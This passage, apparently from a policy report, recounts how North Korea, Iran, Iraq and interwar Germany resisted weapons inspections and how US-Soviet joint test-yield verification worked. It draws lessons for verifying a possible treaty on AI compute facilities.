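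North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE International. It then claimed to be temporarily outside the treaty while it talked to the United States. In September its atomic energy minister told the IAEA that it should not "insist on our acceptance of inspection only", and called the dispute a political issue. The following January, the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that North Korea was still refusing to open the two sites (Hansard (1994)).

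Then North Korea destroyed the other main source of evidence. In May 1994 its technicians unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the Yongbyon reactor and dumped them into baskets in no order. Inspectors had needed to know where each rod had been in the reactor. According to NK News, the mixing was intentional and made it impossible for the IAEA to test how much plutonium the country had already produced.

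In October 1994 the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor and the extraction plant in exchange for fuel oil and two new power reactors. The IAEA could monitor the freeze, but North Korea did not have to settle the question of its past plutonium until much of the first new reactor was built, and construction never got that far. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its final withdrawal from the NPT the next month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA never took samples at the two sites.

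The refusal therefore delayed inspectors and gave North Korea something to bargain with, but it did not hide the deception. The IAEA could conclude without entering either building that the declaration was incomplete, though it could not establish how much plutonium was missing. For the next decade, governments had to rely on rough intelligence estimates, which typically put the missing amount at enough for one or two bombs.

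Those conclusions depended on physical residues that last for decades. The evidence at a compute facility is mostly data, so closing one to inspectors for only a few days might hide as much as North Korea hid by keeping its sites closed for years.

### Parchin

Parchin is a large military complex near Tehran where Iran makes and tests explosives. The IAEA wanted to know whether Iran had used it for tests that compress a metal with conventional explosives to study how the core of a nuclear bomb would behave. The IAEA (2015) described such experiments as "strong indicators of possible nuclear weapon development". The experiments can use a substitute for nuclear material, so even a complete account of Iran's uranium might not reveal them. This also made the legal case for entry harder than in North Korea, because safeguards agreements are about nuclear material.

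Iran voluntarily let IAEA inspectors into its Parchin military site twice in 2005. In January, the IAEA identified four areas of interest, and Iran let it choose one, where inspectors picked five buildings to visit. They returned in November to see others. The inspectors noticed nothing unusual, and their samples showed no nuclear material. After both visits, the IAEA received information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber for explosives tests at Parchin in 2000, in a building the inspectors had not known to visit.

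The IAEA asked to see that building at Parchin in January and February 2012, and Iran refused. Iranian officials argued that Parchin was a conventional military site that inspectors had already visited, and that the two sides first had to agree on how to conduct the whole inquiry. The IAEA did not request a special inspection this time.

Soon after the first request, satellite images began to show changes at the site. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Workers demolished smaller structures nearby, scraped away soil over a wide area, covered the main building and later laid asphalt around it. Iran attributed some of the activity to road works. Inspectors could document each stage from the images, but they could not tell what, if anything, the workers were removing.

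### Who took the samples

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear agreement with six world powers and separately promised the IAEA that it would help settle the questions about its past nuclear activities. On 20 September Director General Yukiya Amano and the head of his inspectorate visited the building, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of NPT Safeguards & relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2015). The IAEA had by then waited more than three and a half years for access.

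Iran, the country under suspicion, collected the samples at its Parchin military site by wiping surfaces while the IAEA monitored the process, a kind of observer-based inspection. Amano said the samples came from places of interest to the IAEA and that his staff had authenticated them through an established procedure (Tasnim's *IAEA Chief Confirms Integrity of Iran's Parchin Sampling Process* (2015)). He had already objected to suggestions that he was leaving inspections to Iran. Reuters' *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site* (2015) quoted his claim of "significant progress".

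Supporters considered the arrangement a workable compromise. Iran could tell its generals that no foreigner had collected material on the base, and the IAEA got samples it would not otherwise have had, along with a visit by its two most senior officials. Critics called the arrangement self-inspection. A newspaper report from that October, *IAEA completes investigation into Iran's nuclear past*, described the sampling as "highly controversial". Olli Heinonen, who had led the IAEA's Iran inquiry until 2010, said he knew of no other case in which a country under investigation had collected the samples itself.

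Monitoring can show that nobody swapped the samples, but it shows less reliably that the person taking them wiped the right places thoroughly. Still, the results suggest that the method was not simply a sham. The laboratory found two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. These were too few to prove that Iran had used nuclear material there, but someone who had rigged the sampling would presumably have handed over nothing suspicious.

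The long delay probably did more damage than letting Iranians take the samples. Amano found an empty building with signs of recent renovation and no chamber. The IAEA concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had been a chemical store, and that work done there since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened. It still judged, from documents, interviews and other sources, that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on work relevant to a nuclear explosive. It found that some activities had continued later, but had not gone beyond studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The Board closed the inquiry in December 2015.

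The refusal gave Iran time to alter the building, and the eventual visit removed an obstacle to lifting sanctions. Iran may not have kept the secret, though. In 2018 Israel seized part of an Iranian archive, and outside analysts who studied it published photographs of what appears to be the chamber.

### Access after the bombing

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time over nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law that suspended cooperation with the agency and required its Supreme National Security Council to approve any inspections. The IAEA replied, as Blix had to North Korea, that the agreement remained in force and Iran could not suspend it.

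The most urgent concern was a stockpile of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, has said it could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to make them. The IAEA aims to check such material every month. Inspectors last saw it on 10 June 2025, according to *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog* in The New Indian Express.

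In August 2025 Iran proposed that the IAEA request each visit to an undamaged facility case by case, and that the two sides negotiate separately over the damaged ones (IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025)). On 9 September IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Under it, Iran was to report on the bombed sites, but it never did. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA Board of Governors passed another resolution criticizing it.

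According to the IAEA, Iran had declared 22 facilities. The June 2025 attacks hit eight of them and left 13 untouched. The remaining one was a new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

| Period | Undamaged facilities | Damaged facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-June to early September 2025 | Bushehr power plant only | None |
| By mid-November 2025 | 7 of 13 | None |
| By 27 February 2026 | 12 of 13 | None |
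| From 28 February to mid-November 2026 | Bushehr power plant only | None |

By February, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility except a power plant in the early stages of construction, which held no nuclear material. Iran was keeping inspectors out of the sites its enemies had bombed while gradually reopening the others. Then the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. The agency returned to Bushehr in June, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), but it received neither access to the other facilities nor information about them.

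On 17 June Trump and the Iranian president signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium while the IAEA watched, as part of a final deal. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*. In September the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)).

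### Iran's reasons for refusing

In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran said that normal inspections under the threat of attack would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". Iran's safeguards agreement contains no security exception, though the phrase resembles the wording of one. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi replied the next day that cooperation could not depend on the removal of perceived threats, but that he was ready to discuss how inspectors would enter the damaged sites (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2026).

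In December 2025, Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, said it would be unwise to tell "the enemy" how badly the attacks had damaged the sites and the material (Radio Farda's *کمالوندی*). This objection is serious because an attacker who learns that the uranium survived in a particular tunnel knows where to aim next, and a satellite cannot easily provide that information. Kamalvandi suggested that Iran might instead account for the material itself and tell the IAEA the result, without inspectors visiting. Iran would then be inspecting itself with much less outside oversight than at Parchin, where the IAEA monitored the sampling.

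Iran also argues that the agreement was designed for peacetime. In August 2026 its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said inspectors could not enter the attacked sites without an approved protocol for wartime conditions (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said states could not bomb safeguarded facilities and then blame Iran for the loss of access.

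Gharibabadi's argument about blame has some merit, because the attacks ended the inspections and bombed tunnels are dangerous to enter. The argument is much weaker for the undamaged research reactor in Tehran, which inspectors had visited several times in late 2025. Iran had also agreed in Cairo to special procedures, but ended them ten weeks later.

### Did inspections help Iran's enemies?

Iran has accused the IAEA of passing on its secrets, or at least failing to protect them. The best-documented incident took place at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant, on 14 May 2025, about a month before the first attacks. Two inspectors took some pages of a questionnaire about the plant's design back to Vienna instead of leaving them in the IAEA's office on site. The IAEA returned the pages on 26 May and said it regretted the oversight. Iran barred both inspectors in August.

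The IAEA called this unjustified. It acknowledged that the pages described part of the plant's interior, but said that they did not compromise the plant's security and that no breach of confidentiality had occurred. The IAEA may well be right, but a host cannot confirm what happened to papers during twelve days outside its control. Any inspectorate will make ordinary mistakes like this, and this one gave Iran a reason to remove two experienced inspectors.

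The broader accusations are less well supported, and none links a particular document to a particular strike. In June 2025 Iranian media published documents that supposedly proved collusion between the IAEA and Israel, but The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper, reported that some were public records of Grossi's visits. In September 2026 Iran said that earlier leaks had helped saboteurs attack its facilities (IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026)). Two months later Eslami accused Grossi himself of relaying information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026)).

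Iran's enemies may have learned about its nuclear sites without a leak, because the IAEA regularly reports to its member states, including the United States and Israel, on the size of Iran's stockpile and the work at its named facilities. IAEA chief Grossi also speaks publicly about what he knows. When he said in Washington that the new Isfahan plant was underground, Iran's mission in Vienna called his remarks "deeply troubling" (Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*). Stricter rules on handling documents would not prevent this, because the purpose of the inspections is to tell other governments what inspectors found. The parties to a compute treaty would have to decide how much they learn about each facility beyond whether it complied.

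### What the IAEA can tell from outside

Satellite pictures have shown the IAEA which buildings the attacks damaged. In early 2026 they also showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The vehicles might have been removing uranium, clearing rubble or reinforcing the entrance. The IAEA said that without access it could not confirm the purpose of similar activity at the bombed enrichment plants.

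Inspectors in North Korea had samples that contradicted the country's declaration, but in Iran they have only an old inventory and no recent measurements to compare it with. By 13 November 2026, they had not checked Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months. That day the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Tabnak pointed out that this is not a finding that Iran has diverted any. Iran's refusal to allow inspections has kept both possibilities open, which may protect the uranium from another attack but also gives Iran's enemies a reason to assume the worst.

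Grossi has suggested revising the Cairo agreement, asked Iran to consider gradual steps, and said he will take its legitimate security concerns into account. In a letter of 3 November, Iran replied that normal inspections were impossible while Trump was threatening further attacks, but affirmed its "firm commitment" to resume them when conditions allow, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The day before the first attacks, Iran had told the IAEA about the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were about to visit the plant when the bombing began, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is.

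## Forced inspection in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

North Korea and Iran could keep sites closed because the UN Security Council did not force them open. The Council did try to force inspections on Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. It ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and kept an oil embargo in place until Iraq complied. The United States and Britain were also willing to bomb Iraq. Even so, Iraq repeatedly won limits on what inspectors could do. The victors of the First World War had met some of the same problems in Germany.

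### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles allowed Allied officers to go anywhere in Germany, as often as they liked, to check that the government was disposing of its surplus weapons. Germany had no real say in the terms and had to pay for the inspectors. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, counts 33,381 inspections by the Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control, which had about 400 officers.

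German liaison officers often obstructed the Allied inspectors they were supposed to help. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968) describes officers who failed to turn up, which gave the commander of a barracks an excuse to refuse entry. The Allied naval inspectors believed that liaison officers were helping to hide war material. In the autumn of 1922, crowds in two Bavarian towns stoned Allied vehicles. The inspectors began paying informers up to 2.5% of the value of any hidden weapons they helped to find.

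Britain and France disagreed about why Germany was obstructing inspections. British officials thought that the German government was mostly unable to meet its deadlines, and they preferred to negotiate. French officials saw deliberate evasion and wanted to occupy more German territory. France held four of the commission's nine votes and a French general chaired it, so Britain had the commission switch from majority to unanimous decisions in 1923. This gave British officers a veto, and the work slowed considerably.

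The threat of occupation won more cooperation from Germany than occupation itself did. In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and by that autumn Germany had met most of the terms. When France and Belgium did occupy the Ruhr in January 1923, over unpaid reparations, Germany stopped cooperating and inspections ceased for nearly two years. Inspectors then made more than 2,000 visits in a general inspection and found that Germany had complied in 95% of cases.

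After the Locarno agreements of 1925 improved relations, the Allies no longer wanted to fight over the remaining issues. They agreed to withdraw the commission in late 1926, only days after the Manchester Guardian revealed that the German military was producing warplanes and poison gas in the Soviet Union. The inspectors' right to enter every factory in Germany had not helped them find this production abroad. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the senior French officer, announced that Germany had fully complied, which Time's *Momentous Transition* called untrue.

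### What the Security Council ordered

*Resolution 687 (1991)*, which the UN Security Council adopted on 3 April, went further than the Treaty of Versailles. It gave Iraq 15 days to declare its forbidden weapons and the places that made them. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect chemical, biological and missile sites, including additional sites that UNSCOM chose itself, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear sites. It also made the formal ceasefire conditional on Iraq's acceptance. Iraq accepted within days, but it had just lost a war, so the inspection was forced even though Iraq had agreed to it.

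That June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with uranium-enrichment equipment. The Council responded in August with *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)*, which demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any area, facility, equipment, record or vehicle the inspectors wanted to see. According to a 1996 report by UNSCOM's chairman, *Note by the Secretary-General*, the inspectors could also travel without advance notice, copy documents, interview people and take aerial photographs.

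Neither resolution exempted military bases or state secrets. UN members must carry out the Council's binding decisions, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter that duty prevails over their other treaties. Iraq therefore could not have refused inspection by citing its own secrecy laws, or even a promise of confidentiality to a foreign arms supplier.

But UNSCOM had no troops. If guards kept a gate shut, its chairman could only report the refusal to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto a new measure. Iraq soon learned that it could refuse entry and then negotiate the terms for letting inspectors in.

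### Four days in a car park

On 6 September 1991 Iraq blocked the first inspection team that planned to use its own helicopters. Later that month an IAEA team led by David Kay, an American, searched two buildings in Baghdad and found many documents about Iraq's effort to build a nuclear weapon. According to UNSCOM's chronology, Iraqi officials confiscated some of them, and the inspectors refused to hand over a second set. Iraq would not let the inspectors leave with the second set, so more than forty of them spent four days in the car park, sleeping in their vehicles and briefing journalists by satellite telephone.

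Iraqi officials accused Kay of working for American intelligence. They especially objected to losing personnel records, which could have exposed the country's nuclear scientists to recruitment or assassination. The fear was reasonable, but the inspectors needed to know who had worked on the bomb. After members of the Council threatened to enforce its resolutions, Iraq let the team leave with the documents. The two sides made a joint inventory, which gave Iraq a record of what the team had taken and placed little burden on the inspectors.

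In July 1992 Iraq cited sovereignty in refusing to let inspectors into the Ministry of Agriculture in Baghdad. They watched the building from outside for 17 days, until harassment drove them away. About three weeks after the refusal, a compromise let in inspectors from countries that had not fought against Iraq. They found nothing of interest, but this was weak evidence that the building had held nothing, because Iraq had had several days to remove anything that was there while no one was watching.

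### Rules for sensitive sites

By 1996 UNSCOM was looking less for weapons than for the organisation it believed was hiding them. This led its teams to the Special Republican Guard, the unit that protected President Saddam Hussein. Iraq had a real secret to protect there, because knowing how the Guard moved and communicated would have helped someone kill him. But members of the Guard had also hidden weapons documents, as Iraq admitted in May 1996.

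In June 1996 Iraq denied an UNSCOM team access to four of the six sites it had come to inspect, saying that they concerned national security. The UN Security Council unanimously demanded access on 12 June, but Iraq turned the team away again the next day. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, flew to Baghdad and reached an agreement with Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister. Iraq promised immediate and unrestricted access to every site, and Ekéus issued special procedures for the sites Iraq considered sensitive.

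Under these procedures, Iraq could keep the team at the entrance until a senior official arrived, and then admit only a few inspectors at first. The team could watch the exits while it waited. This was a form of managed access, which countries had already agreed to voluntarily in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraq, however, had been ordered to open everything, and it obtained managed access by refusing. *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities?*, a declassified U.S. Department of Defense paper, reports that Ekéus believed he had no other way to make Iraq comply. He later told the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation of the 2003 war, that the procedures "implied some delay of access" but guaranteed that inspections would take place.

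How much a delay mattered depended on what Iraq was hiding. At a United Nations (1996) briefing that month, Ekéus described how Iraq had kept forbidden weapons on trucks that drove around the country during inspections and returned to their sites when the teams left. Loading a missile onto a truck takes some time, and inspectors at the gate might well see it leave, but they would not see anyone delete a computer file.

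The agreement also gave Iraq a reason to call more places sensitive, and it often did so, according to the Washington Institute, an American research group. Within a month Iraq again blocked a team, on a road that it said ran through "presidential areas". After two failed attempts, Aziz offered to accompany inspectors to the site himself. The site was a transport and communications base of the Special Republican Guard. Iraqi officials said that the objects that had aroused suspicion there, which had the shape and size of Scud missiles, were concrete pillars.

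### Diplomats in the palaces

In December 1997 Iraq formalized this practice, telling Ekéus's successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, that it divided the country's sites into five categories. Butler's report to the United Nations (1997) lists normal sites, which inspectors could enter freely; sites of national-security significance, where the 1996 procedures would mostly apply; presidential and sovereign sites; civilian sites and private homes; and foreign sites such as embassies. Iraq disputed parts of his account. Inter Press Service reported that, according to Butler, Aziz had told him that eight presidential complexes with more than 1,000 buildings were "absolutely off-limits".

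The United States sent more than 25,000 troops to the Persian Gulf. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, went to Baghdad and signed a memorandum with Aziz that opened the eight complexes under special procedures. Annan (1998) set out these procedures in *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General*. UNSCOM or the IAEA would decide when to go in, choose the experts and appoint the leader of each team. At least two senior diplomats would go along to observe whether both sides were acting in good faith. If Iraq objected to inspectors entering a particular building, the inspectors had to consider the objection but could still decide to enter.

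The diplomats' job was therefore to watch the inspectors as much as the palaces. That could have helped both sides, since a neutral witness might have confirmed that a team was looking for weapons and not for the president's private quarters. Eisenstadt (1998), in *Assessing the UN-Iraq Accord*, nevertheless saw the memorandum as a turning point in how the world dealt with Saddam Hussein. The Council endorsed the memorandum unanimously and warned Iraq of the "severest consequences" for violating it.

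*Report of the Special Group established for entries into Iraqi presidential sites* (Dhanapala, 1998) describes visits to all eight complexes between 26 March and 2 April, after Iraq had had a month to prepare. Charles Duelfer, the American who led the experts, reported that Iraq had clearly emptied the sites and that those outside Baghdad contained no documents or computers. The inspectors could map the sites and establish the principle that they were allowed in, but they could not tell whether the sites had ever held anything forbidden.

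### Listening to the president's guards

Iraq had long said that UNSCOM was a cover for American spies. When its foreign minister repeated the charge to Ekéus in October 1996, Ekéus called it baseless. In January 1999 the Washington Post reported that Annan had obtained what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped the United States eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership (Gellman 1999).

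In 1996 and 1997 UNSCOM's own inspectors used commercially available equipment to record the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's security forces, according to a Washington Post article that Klevnas circulated on a mailing list about Iraq. UNSCOM could not decode the recordings alone, so analysts in the United States, Britain and Israel decoded them. The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*, citing the American press, reported that an American device took over in 1998 and sent the intercepted messages by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which passed some of the results back to UNSCOM.

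In March, Gellman described a separate operation that UNSCOM apparently knew nothing about. In 1996, American technicians installed equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi factories to its headquarters in Baghdad. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, which summarised his article, the technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units.

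RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) quotes Butler's denial: "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not!" American officials admitted that they had received intelligence from the inspections but called it a by-product, according to Lippman and Goshko's *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (1999). They said they had not used UNSCOM to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. After Gellman's March article, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM find hidden weapons, but he would not say whether UNSCOM had known about it, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

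The "by-product" defence is plausible for the radio recordings. UNSCOM had a good reason to listen to Saddam Hussein's guards because it suspected them of hiding weapons, and nobody could tell which of their messages were about hiding documents and which were about protecting him before decoding them. The defence does not work for the hidden antennas if Gellman's sources were right that UNSCOM had neither authorised that operation nor benefited from it. Ekéus said in 2002 that the United States had tried to use inspections for its own purposes, including to learn where Saddam Hussein was.

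In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four nights. Their targets included bases of the guards and security services that the equipment had eavesdropped on. The public record does not show that any particular intercept led to a strike. Still, Iraq's accusation that inspection was helping its enemies had much better support than Iran's later claims about the IAEA.

The UN tried to repair the damage in December 1999 by replacing UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Governments had lent UNSCOM many of its staff and continued to pay them, but UNMOVIC employed its inspectors directly. Its chairman, Hans Blix, wanted governments to give him intelligence and expect none in return. These rules were sensible, but they could not stop a determined intelligence service from hiding something in electronic equipment. Saddam Hussein accused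 Blix's teams of intelligence work in January 2003, although no evidence comparable to that against UNSCOM has emerged.

The affair also made later spying objections harder to dismiss. North Korea had already accused inspectors of espionage in 1993, but governments can now cite a documented case in which a powerful member state probably deceived both the inspectorate and the host. The precedent is most worrying for a compute treaty in which one country supplies the monitoring equipment, as the United States did for UNSCOM's cameras.

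### The Council divides

The permanent members agreed more often on Iraq's obligations than on how to respond when it refused to meet them. In June 1996 a speaker in the UN Security Council welcomed the lack of threats in the resolution on access, and mentioned changes that Russia had proposed. In October 1997 France, Russia and China abstained when the Council threatened to restrict Iraqi officials' travel. Iraq ordered the American inspectors out within a week. It let them return in November after Russia mediated. When Butler reported another refusal in December, Crossette (1997), in *UN Takes Up Iraqi Refusal On Inspections*, saw no sign that the Council was ready to act.

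The oil embargo was one cause of the split. Under Resolution 687, Iraq could sell oil freely again once it had met its weapons obligations, and France and Russia wanted the Council to honour this. But in March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons alone. French and Russian companies hoped for business in Iraq, which may have influenced their governments. But France and Russia had a good point, because Iraq had little reason to admit inspectors to its most secret sites if it expected sanctions to continue anyway.

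Iraq suspended most inspections in August 1998. In December, Butler reported that it was still obstructing his teams, and he withdrew them before the American and British bombing began. Newspapers often wrote later that Iraq had expelled them, an error that FAIR, an American media-monitoring group, tried to correct. France did not take part in the bombing and stopped helping to patrol the no-fly zone over southern Iraq. After the withdrawal, no UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq under the Council's resolutions for almost four years, though the IAEA made occasional routine checks of declared nuclear material.

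In the autumn of 2002 the United States threatened to invade, and in November all fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 1441. It declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it "a final opportunity to comply". The resolution let inspectors enter presidential sites on the same terms as any others, ending the 1998 arrangement. They could also freeze a site, so that nothing moved in or out, and take scientists abroad for interviews. On 3 December a team entered a palace in Baghdad after waiting only a few minutes at the gate.

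The vote was unanimous partly because the text left open who would decide that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. The text required the Council to meet and "consider the situation" if Iraq failed to cooperate, and recalled earlier warnings of "serious consequences". France, Russia and China maintained that only a further Council decision could authorise war. The United States considered itself free to act after the Council had discussed the matter. Britain wanted a second resolution for political reasons but eventually argued that it did not need one because Iraq's breach of the ceasefire had revived the Council's 1990 permission to use force.

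Both sides could cite Blix's reports. In January 2003 he said Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. By 7 March he was reporting much better cooperation and thought the remaining tasks would take months. France and Germany, both allies of the United States, wanted more inspectors and more time. Britain, the United States and Spain proposed a draft resolution with a deadline of 17 March. President Jacques Chirac said France would vote against it whatever the circumstances, and the sponsors withdrew it. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

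As in the 1920s, the dispute was partly about whether an imperfect record showed bad faith, and partly about how much force the answer justified. But France wanted to keep using access that the threat of force had produced. The army behind that threat was too large to wait in the desert indefinitely, which limited how long the inspections could last.

### What the inspectors found

By October 1996, UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of more than 480,000 litres of chemical-warfare agent and 28,000 chemical munitions, as well as 48 declared missiles, according to the United Nations. Iraq built the destruction plants and generally cooperated with this work, but it resisted inspection mostly over what it had not declared.

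Iraq had kept back 85 more missiles and over 130 warheads. It admitted this in March 1992 but said it had secretly destroyed them the previous July. The inspectors could verify part of the claim from the remains, but they could not complete the count because Iraq said it had not fully documented the destruction. A government that destroys forbidden weapons without a witness may gain nothing by it, since outsiders cannot tell a destroyed missile from a hidden one.

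Iraq's most successful deception was its biological programme, which inspectors exposed largely by accounting. Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, than its hospitals could use, and about 17 tonnes had no credible explanation. In early 1995 UNSCOM concluded from this and other evidence that a plant called Al Hakam had made biological weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted to an offensive programme but did not admit putting the agents into weapons. Compute accounting would rely on the same comparison between what a country acquires and what it can plausibly use.

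After Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq took inspectors to a chicken farm where boxes of documents were hidden. It blamed him for everything and said that his girlfriend had provided the tip, a story it later withdrew. It also admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents. Inspectors had been in the country for more than four years and had the right to enter any farm, but they had not found the boxes.

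In less than four months, UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, apart from a few old, empty chemical warheads. It also found that the Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq destroyed 72 of these missiles under supervision. American and British officials gave Blix leads from their secret intelligence, but his teams found no forbidden weapons at the places the officials named.

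After the invasion, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group, with more than a thousand staff, to find out what had happened to the weapons. Kay, who led it at first, told the US Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong". Duelfer completed the main report that September. He concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991, ended its nuclear programme the same year, and given up its biological one in the mid-1990s. He also judged that Saddam Hussein wanted to restart some of this work once sanctions ended, but found no written plan.

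If Duelfer was right, many of the guard bases and palaces that caused the crises of 1996 to 1998 probably held few or no forbidden weapons, though some may have held documents. Iraq's security objection was at least partly sincere, even though it sounded like a pretext. Duelfer also found that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he still had chemical weapons. He had a reason to hide weakness, as the British did when their arsenal was depleted between the wars, and full disclosure would have removed the protection that Iran's uncertainty gave him.

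Coercion got weapons destroyed that Iraq would have kept, got inspectors into sites after Iraq had refused them entry, and made rearmament much harder, although these results were partly due to sanctions, which caused terrible suffering among ordinary Iraqis. But coercion could not show that a government with a record of lying was now telling the truth. In early 2003, Iraq dug up fragments of biological bombs that it said it had destroyed in 1991, so that inspectors could count them. A company could not prove in this way that it had deleted a forbidden AI model, because deletion leaves no physical fragments.

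Even control of the whole country did not produce a complete account of Iraq's chemical weapons. Between 2004 and 2011, American troops came across about 5,000 old chemical munitions, some still dangerous. All dated from before 1991, and many were so corroded that Iraq may have lost track of them.

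## Joint measurement of secret weapons

The Security Council could order a defeated Iraq to open its sites, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not force inspections on each other. Each side's experts could measure only what the other side allowed, and usually each had to grant the same right in return. From 1988 they found ways to check a nuclear explosion and a missile in its container while hiding most of what the instruments could have recorded. A later attempt to do the same for the plutonium in warheads produced working equipment but no agreement.

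### A limit that was hard to measure

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing it, but the US Senate did not approve it until 1990, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately.

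American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. The waves' strength rises with the logarithm of the explosive power, but also depends on the rock. Hot rock deep under the Nevada test site weakens the waves, so the same explosion looks bigger at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. When analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, they estimated its size at 300 kilotons.

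The United States knew it had to correct for this. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that it used only about half the correction that the data suggested, and then accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations through most of the 1980s. Officials also stressed that the estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of appearing to be within the limit, so a government could not count on cheating undetected. Combining three independent kinds of seismic wave would have reduced the uncertainty from a factor of 2 to about 1.5.

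Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted a complete test ban, so he had a stake in showing that seismology was good enough. But the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had reached a similar conclusion in 1988.

### A cable beside the bomb

President Ronald Reagan wanted to replace seismology with an American method called CORRTEX. The verifying side lowers an electrical cable down a second hole, about ten metres from the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and shortens it. Instruments record how fast the cable shortens, and experts calculate the power of the explosion from the speed of the shock and the properties of the rock. An error of one metre in locating the crushing point can change the result by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit.

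In May 1988 the two governments agreed to try out their methods in a Joint Verification Experiment, in which both sides would measure one nuclear explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* says this was the first chance for scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories to work together. American aircraft flew 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment to Semipalatinsk, and the Soviets invited the Americans to drill the hole there with an American rig, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

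In the Nevada test on 17 August, CORRTEX put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, slightly over the limit, while Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. The CORRTEX readings did not really show a violation, because even the method's supporters claimed accuracy only to within a factor of 1.3, and a 140-kiloton explosion could easily produce those readings. The Soviet news agency TASS nevertheless reported them as proof, from the Americans' preferred method, that the Americans had cheated. The test results made it harder to argue that seismology was hopeless and CORRTEX was decisive.

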